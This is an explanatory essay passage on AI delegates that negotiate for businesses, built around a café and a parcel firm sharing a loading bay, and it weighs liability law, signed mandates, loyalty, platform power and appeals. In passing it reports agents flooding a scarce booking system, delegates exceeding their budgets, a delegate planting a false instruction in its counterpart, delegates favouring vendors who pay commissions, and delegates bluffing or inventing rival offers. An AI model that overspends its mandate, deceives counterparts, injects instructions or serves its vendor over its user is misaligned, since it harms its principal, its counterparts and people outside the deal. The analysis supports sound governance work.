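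Similar choices do the most damage when a resource is scarce. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit their jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

More variety wouldn't have solved this by itself. An agent that asks more often than the others may get ahead of them, so delegates built on different models could all have learned to do it. A central AI would have avoided the problem by queuing each job once. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents agree on common practices, but a delegate whose principal is in a hurry would have an incentive to break them. Separate ownership strengthens that incentive, even if it makes the agents less alike. But if a central AI misjudges how much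 the system can handle, everyone suffers from the same mistake. Krier hoped that millions of separate agents would reduce this danger.

The evidence here comes from real markets as well as simulations, although it predates language models. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers used programs that set each seller's price based on the other's, which raised the price of a biology textbook to $23,698,655.93 plus postage. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, as Baronchelli recounts, a large automated sale interacted with high-frequency traders' programs, and American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Those programs belonged to many competing firms, and people traded at the prices they produced, whereas nobody had to buy the textbook.

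## Who answers for what a delegate agrees?

Suppose the café's delegate pays £35 for the 8 o'clock slot although its mandate allows at most £30, and the café has no separate program to block the payment. The café ends up £5 worse off than if it had kept its old slot, and the parcel firm £15 better off. The café objects that it never authorised the price. The firm replies that it couldn't have known that, and it has already told its drivers to come at 9.

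### If the negotiator were a person

The law has dealt with this dispute between humans for centuries. If the café had sent its assistant manager, Sam, with the same instructions, Sam would have had actual authority, which is the power the café gave, to pay up to £30. Sam might also have had apparent authority, which depends on what the café led others to believe. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) explains that an unauthorised person can still count as an agent if outsiders reasonably infer authority from what the principal does or fails to do.

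If the café's owner had told the other businesses to settle bookings with Sam and had honoured every earlier swap, the firm could reasonably assume that Sam was allowed to pay £35. The café would then have to pay, and could try to recover its loss from Sam. Sam's assurance that the price was fine wouldn't be enough to bind the café, because apparent authority has to come from the principal's behaviour.

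An AI delegate can't take Sam's place here. It owns nothing, so suing it would be pointless, and the law doesn't recognise it as a person who can owe duties. Clubic points out that the French rules on mandates, which date from 1804, concern power given to another person, and an AI agent is not a person.

Lawmakers have mostly treated such systems as their users' tools instead. The guide to the Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025), describes them as tools "with no independent will or legal personality". The drafters kept the word "decision" out of a key article in case it implied that a system could make one.

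Treating the delegate as a tool can be harder on the café than agency law would be. Sam's authority had a limit, which the firm might have had reason to suspect. A tool has no authority to exceed, so if the delegate offered £35, that counts as the café's own offer, and the café needs an exception to the rule to get out of it.

### Does the deal bind the café?

The café can't escape a deal just because no human saw it. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 covers contracts made by "electronic agents", which are tools and not agents in the legal sense. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. The Massachusetts version, in the General Court's *Section 14*, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they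 reached.

The Act's drafters had simpler programs in mind, such as one that reorders parts when stock runs low. They expected that programs might one day learn and act autonomously, and left courts to adapt. The Act lets a person undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as ordering 1,000 items instead of 100, if the agent gave no chance to correct it. The person must report the mistake promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. This rule protects people from their own mistakes, not from their machines' mistakes, which are usually left to ordinary contract law.

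The UNCITRAL model law, adopted in July 2024, is more specific. That December, the UN General Assembly recommended that all states consider it, but it has legal force only in countries that have enacted it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action an automated message is. If they haven't agreed on one, the message counts as the action of whoever uses the system to send such messages, even if the result was unexpected.

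Article 8, which countries can choose to leave out, contains the exception the café needs. The parcel firm can't rely on the £35 offer if the café couldn't reasonably have expected its delegate to make it, and if the firm also knew, or should have known, that the café didn't expect it. The café has to satisfy both conditions. This is how they would probably apply to four versions of the dispute:

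| What happened | Could the café have expected it? | Should the firm have known? | Can the firm keep the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The delegate paid £35 and never mentioned its limit | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| The delegate revealed its £30 limit, then paid £35 | Perhaps | Yes | Uncertain |
| The delegate lost a decimal point and paid £3,500 | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| The firm's delegate planted a false instruction to pay £35 | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |

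In the original dispute, it counts against the café that it hid its limit to get a better price, because the firm then had no reason to suspect that £35 was too much. A delegate that carelessly revealed the limit would have bargained worse but given the café a better legal argument.

The table includes "perhaps" because delegates are known to overspend. In the consumer bargaining test by Zhu and colleagues, even the best negotiator sometimes exceeded its budget. A café that had read such results would find it hard to argue that a £5 overspend was unthinkable. Its case would get stronger as delegates became more reliable, because a breach would then be more surprising.

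It's also unclear what the parcel firm "knew" if its delegate read about the £30 limit at midnight and no employee ever saw the message. UNCITRAL's working group considered a rule on this, but left the question to judges. One suggestion was to look for a party's state of mind in how its system was designed and the circumstances in which it was used. Singapore's Court of Appeal had faced the question in 2020, after a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer knew and believed, and held that the trades were valid. That approach suits a program with fixed rules. Nobody at the parcel firm or its vendor decided in advance how a language model would respond to the café's message, so a court would need another test, perhaps what a sensible employee would have understood from the same words.

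### Extra protection for consumers

The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for European law, started from a similar position. Its *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (2022) attribute an automated decision to whoever chose to use the system. In April 2025 the institute adopted more protective model rules for consumers who use digital assistants to deal with businesses. These rules would cover the café's owner when booking a family holiday, but not the café, because it is a business.

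Article 22 of the model rules, as summarised in the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), limits a consumer's responsibility for what an assistant does when it departs from reasonable expectations. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, worried that this could be unfair to traders, who can't foresee when someone else's assistant will misbehave. Tang also doubted that calling the assistant a tool avoids agency law, since parts of the rules resemble it. That doubt seems right, because testing whether an assistant did what its user could reasonably expect is close to testing whether it had authority.

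Like UNCITRAL's text, these are proposals, not laws. Twigg-Flesner, who helped to write them, argues in *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law* that they could be a template for the United Kingdom, and also asks whether consumer law should still assume that consumers know less than traders. A shopper whose delegate has compared every hotel in a city may know more about prices than the hotel does, but may still know very little about the delegate.

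Contracts may help businesses sooner than legislation. In December 2025 the European Law Institute began drafting standard clauses with UNCITRAL for both business and consumer deals. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* lists March 2027 as the project's end date. Meanwhile, the three businesses at the loading bay could sign a one-page agreement that no delegate can commit its principal to more than £30 a morning without confirmation from a named person.

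### What the Air Canada case decided

Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility by distancing itself from its chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. The reply linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,640.36 and applied for the reduction within a week, but the airline refused.

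In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Rivers found that the airline had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy and that the customer, Moffatt, had reasonably relied on the chatbot. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

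The case decided less about who answers for AI agents than people who cite it often suggest. Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that harms them when they rely on it. The tribunal didn't decide whether the chatbot could make a contract or had authority to change the airline's policy. The airline also never produced the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so a better-prepared company might have had a stronger defence.

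The difference would affect how much the café owes. If the £35 deal is a valid contract, the parcel firm can demand £35. If there is no contract but the café carelessly led the firm to believe there was, a court would set damages to put the firm where it would have been without the false information. The firm would have kept its 8 o'clock slot, which is worth £20 more to it than the 9 o'clock one. So it could claim about £20, or nothing if it found out in time to send its vans at 8.

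### Can the café blame the vendor?

If the café has to pay, it may try to recover the £5 from the company that supplied its delegate. The UNCITRAL model law does not preclude such a claim, but gives no rule for deciding it. The outcome would depend largely on why the delegate overspent. The Muse user who set a clear minimum price would have a better case than Matt Robb, the keyboard seller, who chose "always allow".

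The terms of service may also limit how much the vendor has to pay, and the café may struggle to prove what went wrong. UNCITRAL acknowledges that people who use a system may be unable to get information about its design, especially when another company provides the system and the law protects that company's secrets.

At the European Law Institute's webinar, participants discussed whether suppliers are best placed to avoid these risks. Tang thought some liability rules could burden suppliers too heavily, and Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that overly rigid obligations might discourage innovation. These objections are stronger for some mistakes than for others. A vendor that invites customers to enter a maximum price can check each payment against it with a few lines of ordinary code, written once for all its customers. It seems fair to make the vendor pay if it doesn't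 do this, but much less fair to make it pay whenever a delegate misjudges which of two hotels a customer would like.

The operator of the booking system could also be liable, but only for its own faults, such as changing £25 to £35 while passing on a message.

### What the records can prove

IDM's *AI Agents Could Soon Be Making Deals With Each Other* reports that lawyers at Gilbert + Tobin see a need to link every agent to a legally responsible person or company. It also describes a proposal for trusted intermediaries to certify that link without revealing everything about the person, similar to the way a SIM card ties a phone to a customer.

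Identity alone wouldn't settle the loading bay dispute, because nobody doubts whose delegate it was. The café needs to show what it authorised, and could do so with a digitally signed mandate. The café signs with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from the private key and that nobody has altered the text since.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
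|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | The delegate is connected to the café | Whether the café allowed this deal |
| Signed mandate | What the café's key authorised | Whether the delegate obeyed it |
| Log of messages | What each side offered, and when | Why the model made the offer |
| Record of revocation | When the café withdrew its authority | Whether the firm knew in time |

If the café signs a mandate, it must decide whether to let the parcel firm see that its delegate can agree to at most £30. If the firm can see the limit, the café is far less likely to lose the legal dispute over £35, but the firm will ask for £30 every morning. If the firm can't see it, the mandate does little to show that the firm should have known about the limit.

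The café could sign a higher limit for the firm to see, say £40, and privately give its delegate the real limit of £30. This hides its reservation value, but if the delegate agreed to £35, the café would have to honour the deal because it had told the firm that its delegate could go up to £40. The café would therefore risk paying up to £10 more than its real limit to keep that limit private.

It could also publish a cryptographic commitment, a code calculated from the £30 limit and a long random number. Later it would reveal both, and anyone could recalculate the code to confirm that it hadn't changed the limit since. (Without the random number, the firm could calculate the code for every likely price and see which one matched.) The commitment would help in a claim against the vendor, but it wouldn't prove that the firm knew the limit when it made the deal.

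A better arrangement for this dispute is to have a trusted program hold the signed mandate and check only one price per deal against it, the final one. The program would reject £35, and the deal would stop before anyone relied on it.

Logs are most convincing when both sides keep copies and each signs its own messages, since a log that only the café controls could be incomplete. A model's later explanation of why it overspent is much weaker evidence, because it may not describe what produced the offer.

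Authority can also end during a negotiation. Suppose the café cancels the mandate at 5.58 p.m. and the delegate, which hasn't received the cancellation, closes the deal at 5.59. In agency law, apparent authority can outlast actual authority until the other side has reason to know that the actual authority has ended. The firm could therefore argue that it checked the mandate at 5.50 and found it valid. Giving every mandate an early expiry time reduces this risk, and requiring a fresh check when the deal closes nearly removes it.

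None of these records helps much if someone hijacks the delegate, because the certificate and signature would both be genuine. Gilbert + Tobin's lawyers expect a new kind of identity theft, in which scammers take control of a person's agent and use it to make deals in that person's name. A payment limit would at least cap the loss.

### Serving someone else

A delegate can stay within its mandate and still be disloyal. Suppose the café lets it spend up to £110 a week on milk. One dairy charges £100, and another charges £104 for the same milk but pays the delegate's vendor £3 for each order. If the delegate chooses the second dairy, the café pays £4 more, and every record shows a valid purchase below the limit.

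Reisman and Whitt (2024) argue in *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy* that the essential question about any agent is "whom does it serve?" They separate an agent's capability from what they call its agentiality, the degree to which it has real authority to represent its user and does so faithfully. A delegate can become far more capable while remaining just as loyal to the company that built it. Reisman and Whitt want to draw on the duties of fiduciaries, traditionally good faith, care and loyalty, which bind people such as trustees and lawyers who must by law put someone else's interests first.

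Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers pointed out that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients. An equivalent rule for delegates would forbid the café's delegate from buying the £104 milk unless the café had another reason to want it. Article 12 of the European Law Institute's model rules for consumers also addresses conflicts of interest.

A delegate can't owe a fiduciary duty, so the vendor would have to owe it, and the vendor may have customers on both sides of a deal. If the café and the parcel firm both use Dots, OpenAI would owe each of them loyalty in a negotiation over the same £10 surplus. A law firm in that position would normally have to withdraw or get both clients' informed consent, but a vendor with millions of users can't withdraw whenever two of them negotiate with each other. It could keep their information separate and promise not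 to favour either, but it would then be closer to neutral than loyal.

Breaches would also be hard to detect. The café sees the milk it bought but not the offer its delegate passed over. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people didn't reliably notice when a weaker agent got them worse results, and a commission of a few pounds would be no easier to spot. Disclosure would help only if the café read it and had time to compare prices, which is the work it wanted to avoid. Auditors could do better by giving a delegate the same request hundreds of times, with and without a commission, and checking whether its choices changed.

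Money is a further obstacle. Reisman and Whitt expect businesses to resist agents that serve users faithfully, because the incentives favour agents that serve platforms. A ban on commissions would remove one source of income for free delegates, and some people might prefer a slightly disloyal delegate to a monthly fee. Reisman and Whitt instead rely partly on competition, and want open standards that would let a user's chosen agent deal with any other company's systems, so that customers could leave a vendor they distrusted. But customers can't respond to disloyalty they don't discover, so switching would work best alongside audits.

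### How hard may a delegate bargain?

Even a perfectly loyal delegate might owe something to the other side. On 18 October 2026 the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms to learn how lawyers represent their clients while respecting fair outcomes. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* summarises the story, which cites two people familiar with the company's thinking. Anthropic was working on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests, and was considering signed documents that would verify a user's instructions and the rules an agent must follow. The Insider adds that the company was studying how insistent agents should be. Anthropic declined to comment.

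American law has let electronic agents make contracts for a quarter of a century, so the company overstated the gap when it wrote in April that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". The claim is closer to the truth for rules on loyalty and on conduct during negotiations.

One starting point is the American Bar Association's model rules, which forbid lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side. A claim about the lowest price a client will accept ordinarily doesn't count as a statement of material fact, because negotiators don't expect such claims to be literally true. By that standard, the parcel firm's delegate could insist on £26 when its real limit was £20, but it couldn't invent a rival offer of £29 from the clinic.

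A delegate could also follow a stricter rule and refuse to bluff at all. It could still keep its limit private by declining to discuss it. This might cost its principal some money against opponents that bluff freely, but a business that deals with it every morning would have more reason to trust what it says.

The principal may have to answer for a delegate's lies. Under article 10 of the UNCITRAL model law, using an automated system doesn't by itself excuse anyone for breaking a law. Fraud is harder to establish, because it normally requires someone to know that a statement is false or not to care whether it is true. A café owner who never told the delegate to lie may not have known that its statements were false. A court might still find the owner careless, particularly if the delegate had been caught lying before.

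For an AI delegate, honesty may include disclosing that it is a machine. A model bill from the American campaign group Public Citizen would make it an unfair or deceptive practice to do business with consumers through a chatbot that could pass for a human without clearly notifying them. The bill protects consumers, so it would do little for a company whose employee answers a call from a customer's Muse. That employee has much the same interest in knowing that the caller is a machine, if only because an agent can keep arguing for hours and costs almost nothing to run.

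A duty to produce fair outcomes is harder to justify. If the café's delegate could get the slot for £21 but paid £25 because that seemed fairer, it would be giving away £4 of the café's money. A human negotiator would need the client's permission for that, and a vendor that builds this into its delegates should at least tell customers before they sign up. Rules against lying and prompt injection don't raise this problem, because they restrict how a delegate bargains, not how much it may win. These rules may not cost customers much either, since Anthropic's book traders gained so little from ruthless instructions.

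Anthropic is also trying to decide how much an agent should trust the other agents it meets. A delegate that believes everything will accept worse terms because of the clinic's imaginary £29 offer, but one that is too suspicious may turn down a genuine swap and leave the café with the 9 o'clock slot. Signed mandates would help a delegate check claims about authority, but it would still have to judge for itself whether the parcel firm had an urgent delivery.

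## Who sets the rules of the shared space?

Somebody has to run the system that carries the signed mandates, shared logs and conflict reports. At the loading bay, that would probably be the owner. The owner could then decide which delegates may take part, what form their messages must take, whose offers appear first and who is right in a dispute. With those powers, the owner could strongly influence who gets the 8 o'clock slot without assigning it. Using delegates may therefore only move power from whoever makes the decisions to whoever runs the platform.

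### Power over admission, order and format

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) predicts that the first successful agents will mostly belong to platform companies and will help those companies watch users more closely, steer their attention, take a larger cut of their transactions and police their behaviour. The paper recommends agents that users control themselves. That would make the café's delegate more loyal to the café, but it would still have to negotiate with the parcel firm's delegate in a shared space.

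Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab leads Project NANDA, which is trying to build an open network for agents. Walsh reports in *Who will own the AI agent economy?* that Raskar thinks the biggest business opportunities lie in services agents will need, such as ways to prove their identity, find one another, check reputations and settle disputes. A company that controlled those services could shut out any delegate, no matter who built it. Raskar hopes agents will develop like the web, whose basic protocols no single company controls, but he thinks nine out of ten paths lead to corporate control. That figure is a guess by someone who is building the alternative.

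Even the order of a list can matter. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed tests in which language models chose between two descriptions of the same item, with each pair shown in both orders. In the median set of tests, order alone decided 40% of the choices. One model picked the first description 92% of the time in one set, while another picked the second about 90% of the time. These were older models, but an owner of the shared space who knew which model each business used could exploit these biases by reordering offers, without hiding any.

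The choice of message format can also favour one side. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, imagine two parties choosing between free conversation and fixed forms. Conversation is worth 5 to the party with the stronger model and 3 to the other, while forms are worth 3 to the first and 5 to the second. If they choose different formats, each loses 2. An operator can get both to choose conversation by promising a bonus of 8 to anyone who chooses it when the other doesn't. Conversation is then each party's best choice whatever the other does, so both choose it and the operator never pays the bonus.

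The total is 8 with either format, so an operator that cares only about the total has no reason to prefer one. But its choice moves 2 points from one party to the other. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's fairer solution, the operator tosses a coin and recommends the same format to both parties, which gives each an average of 4. Neither party could gain by ignoring the recommendation, but both would have to trust the operator to toss the coin fairly.

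### Terms with no author

Baronchelli describes the problem with terms from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who called a representative an "actor" and the person who owns the representative's words and actions the "author". When the café's delegate pays £25 within its mandate, the café is that deal's author. The customs that grow out of many such deals, like the six o'clock deadline that hurt the clinic, have no author, so the clinic has nobody to ask for a change.

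Baronchelli thinks a few rival platforms are more likely to emerge than the single sovereign Hobbes proposed as a cure for disorder. Each platform would govern its own agents tightly, but nobody could settle disputes between platforms. If Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dot had a dispute over a booking, each company could discipline its own agent, but neither could impose a settlement on both.

Baronchelli prefers the way markets divide powers among institutions. In a stock market, for example, an exchange matches buyers with sellers, a clearing house completes the trades, and a public regulator can punish the exchange itself. At the loading bay, the owner could run the booking software, the three businesses could agree on the terms, an outside arbitrator could hear complaints, and the council could limit noise. Nobody could then both write a rule and judge whether they had applied it fairly.

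Setting up these institutions is a lot of work for one bay whose best schedule is worth £110 a morning. It would make more sense for all the bays in a city. The institutions also have to be independent of one another, which they wouldn't be if the owner chose and paid the arbitrator. Agoran, the mobile-network marketplace, has legislative, executive and judicial branches, but a customer who distrusts the marketplace can't get an independent judgment from one of its own branches.

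### One operator, a shared agreement or public rules

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under common rules, which the report calls federated governance. In the third, agents meet in an open environment with no central authority, and any shared standards are voluntary.

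The loading bay suits federated governance, which can take two forms. The participants can write the rules together, or one party can set the terms on which everyone else joins, as Amazon does for the retailers whose pricing software competes on its marketplace. Both need an agreement on duties, liability and disputes, and technical systems to support that agreement.

Some controls apply to a single deal. Reid and colleagues recommend a final confirmation of the terms, which would show whether a mandate had changed during the talks. They also recommend a cooling-off period in which a principal could still step in. At the bay, delegates could settle swaps by six and let either business withdraw until seven.

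Other controls require a view of the whole market. Each business can sign the log of its own delegate's actions, but the signature proves only that the business vouched for the log, not that the events happened. Someone also has to combine the logs to look for patterns that no single business can see, such as several sellers raising their prices together. Reid and colleagues don't expect voluntary restraint to stop agents from overusing a shared resource, so the operator can impose quotas or pause the system when they do.

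They recommend keeping the triggers for such a pause secret so that agents can't get around them. But a business can't check whether an operator has applied a secret rule fairly, so an independent auditor would need to know the triggers.

A single operator can fix a fault quickly and apply the same rules to everyone. Its users can complain about a bad rule or leave, but leaving means little if there is only one bay. Reid and colleagues leave market failures out of their analysis and treat a platform's own agents as ordinary participants. That is a large omission for anyone worried about platform power, because a platform may rank its own offers alongside its rivals', which an ordinary participant can't do.

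If the three businesses write the rules themselves, they have all consented to them and can renegotiate them, but they have little reason to protect anyone else. Reid and colleagues want common rules that require firms to monitor their agents for collusion, but firms that profit from collusion are unlikely to write a strict rule.

Public regulation can protect outsiders and bind firms that would never join a voluntary agreement. But it is slower, and a council lacks current local details, such as whether the clinic's vaccines arrived this morning. Participants should probably set the everyday terms, while public law sets minimum protections, including independent appeals and a right to take one's records to another platform. Public law matters even more in open environments. Reid and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that uses a public directory to pick a comparison tool, which turns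 out to skew its results. In their example, no review board can remove the tool, and the buyer has nowhere to complain.

### Designing an economy for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them Google DeepMind researchers, propose designing agent markets before they emerge by accident. Their main concern is "permeability", or how easily events in an agent market affect the human economy and vice versa. A market where Muses spend their users' money is more permeable than a simulation with play money, which is almost sealed off.

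Tomašev and colleagues expect a large agent economy with few barriers between it and the human economy, unless people choose otherwise. They suggest that agents could use their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a crash among agents would do less damage outside. They admit that a completely sealed market would be useless, and that no single company or government can set the degree of separation. A separate currency would limit only financial losses. If the bay's delegates traded slots for tokens, a software fault couldn't empty the café's bank account, but it could still send the vans at the wrong time.

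They also propose giving every user the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose "envy test" asks whether anyone would prefer somebody else's purchases and leftover money to their own. Suppose each business at the bay starts with 50 tokens and can later spend each token on something worth £1 to it. In the auction, 8 o'clock sells for 35 tokens, 9 o'clock for 12, and 10 o'clock for nothing. This is what each business thinks the three results are worth:

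| | 8 o'clock and 15 tokens (café) | 9 o'clock and 38 tokens (parcel firm) | 10 o'clock and 50 tokens (clinic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café | £65 | £58 | £60 |
| Parcel firm | £75 | £78 | £60 |
| Clinic | £45 | £68 | £70 |

Each business values its own result most, so the auction passes the test. It also produces the best schedule, and a business with more money can't simply outbid the others.

But the auction only works if someone can cancel the existing bookings, and the parcel firm would object to losing the 8 o'clock slot it already holds. The tokens must also be worth about the same to everyone, and the delegates must bid accurately. Equal token budgets would reduce the effect of wealth, but Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may still bid better. They expect agents to negotiate so often that small advantages add up, and people who gain from better agents could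 then afford even better ones.

Tomašev and colleagues propose automated overseers that constantly watch the market and flag possible fraud or instability. A second automated system could freeze a transaction while it gathers evidence, and human experts would review the hardest cases. Regulators could revoke an agent's credentials and might even ban dealings with unregistered agents. This monitoring depends on harmful deals looking unusual. If delegates customarily ignored the clinic's late requests, an overseer might never flag the practice, because every refusal would look normal. Registration also gives somebody the power to exclude a delegate from the whole market. Tomašev and colleagues want open standards to stop companies from building closed markets, but a public registry would still need a way to challenge a decision not to register a delegate.

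### Rules about which delegates people may send

Madmon and Tennenholtz would intervene earlier, when people choose their delegates. They call the party that intervenes a mediator, but it can ban options and pay people, so it is much closer to an operator than to a mediator that only makes suggestions.

In their first example, two parties each choose a strong or a cheap model, and the second can also add a tool that looks up market prices. Each saves money by choosing the cheap model whatever the other does, and the tool helps the second party take a larger share. They therefore end up with two cheap models and the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. With two strong models and no tool, they would get 3.91 and 4.23, but neither has a reason to make that choice alone.

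Banning the tool raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47, although both parties still choose cheap models. The first party now gets 4.62, but the second gets 3.85, down from 3.90. A rule that increases the total can therefore leave someone slightly worse off, and that person may reasonably ask who authorised it.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also used results from real bargaining between 13 language models. They calculated which models two self-interested parties would choose, then restricted the choice to Google's Gemini family. This raised the parties' combined payoff by about 11%, but only when the rule also excluded Gemini 1.5 Flash. If that older model was available, both parties could settle on it and do worse than with no restriction. Recommending particular pairs of models, and giving the parties vouchers if both followed the recommendation, raised the combined payoff by about 30%. The vouchers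 would cost about a third of that gain.

These calculations assume that the parties are rational and that the operator knows how every pair of models will perform. The Gemini result shows how much depends on that knowledge, which goes out of date with every new release. The calculations also assume that the operator wants the highest total for its users. An operator that sold Gemini models would have a reason to require them even if this made its users worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that intervention can stifle innovation and harm people outside the negotiation. They suggest including those people in the calculation, though someone would first have to identify them.

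### The resident without a delegate

Suppose a resident who works nights lives above the loading bay and is asleep by 9. The café's milk delivery at that time doesn't wake them, but the parcel vans would. If the café and the parcel firm swap slots, the resident loses £15. The café and the firm gain £10 between them, so their delegates agree to the swap, even though it leaves all three £5 worse off in total.

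Tomašev and colleagues say that people without agents, or who don't want one, would need some additional protection, but they don't specify it. The resident could have a publicly funded delegate, a veto, or a right to compensation. The results depend on how much the noise really costs:

| Remedy | If the resident loses £15 | If the resident loses £5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Swap; total −£5; resident −£15 | Swap; total +£5; resident −£5 |
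| Public delegate that can only bargain | No swap; total £0; resident pays £10 to £15 | Swap; total +£5; resident −£5 |
| Veto | No swap; total £0; resident £0 | Swap if they agree a payment; total +£5; resident £0 to +£5 |
| Full compensation | No swap; total £0; resident £0 | Swap; total +£5; resident £0 |

A public delegate would prevent the harmful swap by paying the two businesses at least the £10 they would have gained. The resident would sleep but would be paying for a quiet morning that used to be free. The café and the parcel firm could threaten the same swap the next day, or propose swaps they didn't want just to collect the money. The resident therefore needs both a delegate and some right the delegate can bargain with.

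A veto would give the resident that right. If the noise cost the resident only £5, the businesses could offer £7 for permission and everyone would gain. But the resident might hold out for £12 and lose the deal. And if thirty households had vetoes, any one of them could block the deal.

Compensation works best in the table because the businesses have to count the resident's loss as their own cost. It also doesn't require the resident to negotiate. But the loss is hard to measure. If an assessor valued a £15 loss at £8, the swap would go ahead, the businesses would share £2, and the resident would be £7 worse off. A resident who exaggerated a £5 loss could block a good swap. For ordinary noise, a published rate that the council reviews every year would probably be good enough. A veto is better when a mistake would be serious or money couldn't make up for it.

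### Writing for a machine reader

The resident could write to the businesses without a delegate, but a model might read the letter, and models seem biased toward model-written text. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave language models pairs of descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a model. When GPT-4 had written the model's version, the models chose it 89% of the time, while human judges chose it 36%. The gap was smaller for research abstracts (78% for models, 61% for humans) and film summaries (70% and 58%).

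Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", in which people have to pay for a good model to be heard by other models. Their human baseline came from only 13 research assistants, and the models they tested are now old. But careless human writing probably doesn't explain their result. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reply to Yu et al* that the product descriptions came from real shopping sites, whose sellers often hire professional writers.

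The resident probably wouldn't need the same model as the reader. Żatuchin found that models from several companies all chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time. Their extra preference for their own writing averaged 1.9 percentage points across the three kinds of text, which could be due to chance. The test would almost certainly have detected a five-point preference, but it could have missed one of two or three points.

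A public delegate could therefore help the resident simply by rewriting the letter. The operator could make this fairer by collecting complaints on a form that asks for the time, the type of harm and the amount, so that style matters less. A person should still read whatever doesn't fit on the form.

### Where to appeal

Baronchelli's practical test is whether you can reach someone with the authority to put things right when an outcome produced by many agents harms you. The café has ways to challenge a £35 deal under existing law, but a pattern of deals in which every principal kept to its mandate is much harder to challenge.

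Suppose thirty neighbours each lose 50p when the parcel vans come at 9. Nobody will file a claim for 50p. If the swap happens on twenty mornings, each neighbour loses £10 and together they lose £300, while the café and the parcel firm gain £200. An appeals body that examined one morning at a time would dismiss every complaint as trivial.

Small losses can also build up for someone who has a delegate. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) warns that a platform's slight biases can accumulate over many steps, even when each step appears to benefit the user. Every receipt could still be valid, as with the café's overpriced milk.

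Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, argue that responsibility becomes hard to trace when an outcome emerges from many systems, and that occasional checks after the event can't keep up, so they want continuous oversight. For the neighbours, this would mean a body that took their complaints together, whichever company's delegates had made the deals. It would need both businesses' signed logs to count the swaps and compare noisy mornings with quiet ones. The neighbours shouldn't have to prove which message between the delegates caused the harm.

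The body would also need enforcement powers. It could order compensation for a morning's lost sleep and add a £15 charge to future swaps. The businesses would then stop swapping unless they gained more than £15 from each swap. As a legal basis for such orders, Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as one accountable entity, much as the law treats a company. This fits two businesses that swap slots every day better than it fits thousands of strangers whose delegates have drifted towards the same price. In a large market, a small levy on every deal could fund compensation without proof of who was to blame, although careful principals would then pay for careless ones.

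The owner shouldn't run the appeals, especially if it earns a fee from each swap. Software could group similar complaints and calculate the losses, but the neighbours should be able to appeal its decision to a person who can overrule it and change the bay's rules.

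## Which decisions should stay with people?

An appeal to a person comes after the harm. People can also step in earlier, but a delegate that asks about every decision saves its principal no work, so the principal has to choose which decisions it wants to be asked about.

### Four jobs for the principal

A principal can set the mandate, answer questions during the talks, approve the deal, or review it later and perhaps undo it. Suppose the café's owner forgot to tell the delegate that the café will be closed for repairs on Thursday, and the delegate is about to pay £25 for that day's 8 o'clock slot. Each of these roles gives the owner a different chance to catch the mistake.

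| Job | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the mandate | Anything the owner remembers beforehand, such as the closure | Wishes the owner forms only after hearing an offer |
| Answering questions | Gaps that the delegate notices | Mistakes that the delegate is sure about |
| Approving the deal | A wrong day, price or term | A better offer that the delegate turned down |
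| Reviewing or undoing | Patterns across many deals | Harm that nobody can reverse |

In Project Deal, people could only set the mandate, while Cognizant's arbiter also requires the buyer to approve the price. Approval would probably protect the café here, because the owner would see the word "Thursday". It wouldn't help if the delegate had ignored an offer of £22, because £25 looks like a good price and the owner would have to read the log to discover the lower offer.

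### When a question is worth asking

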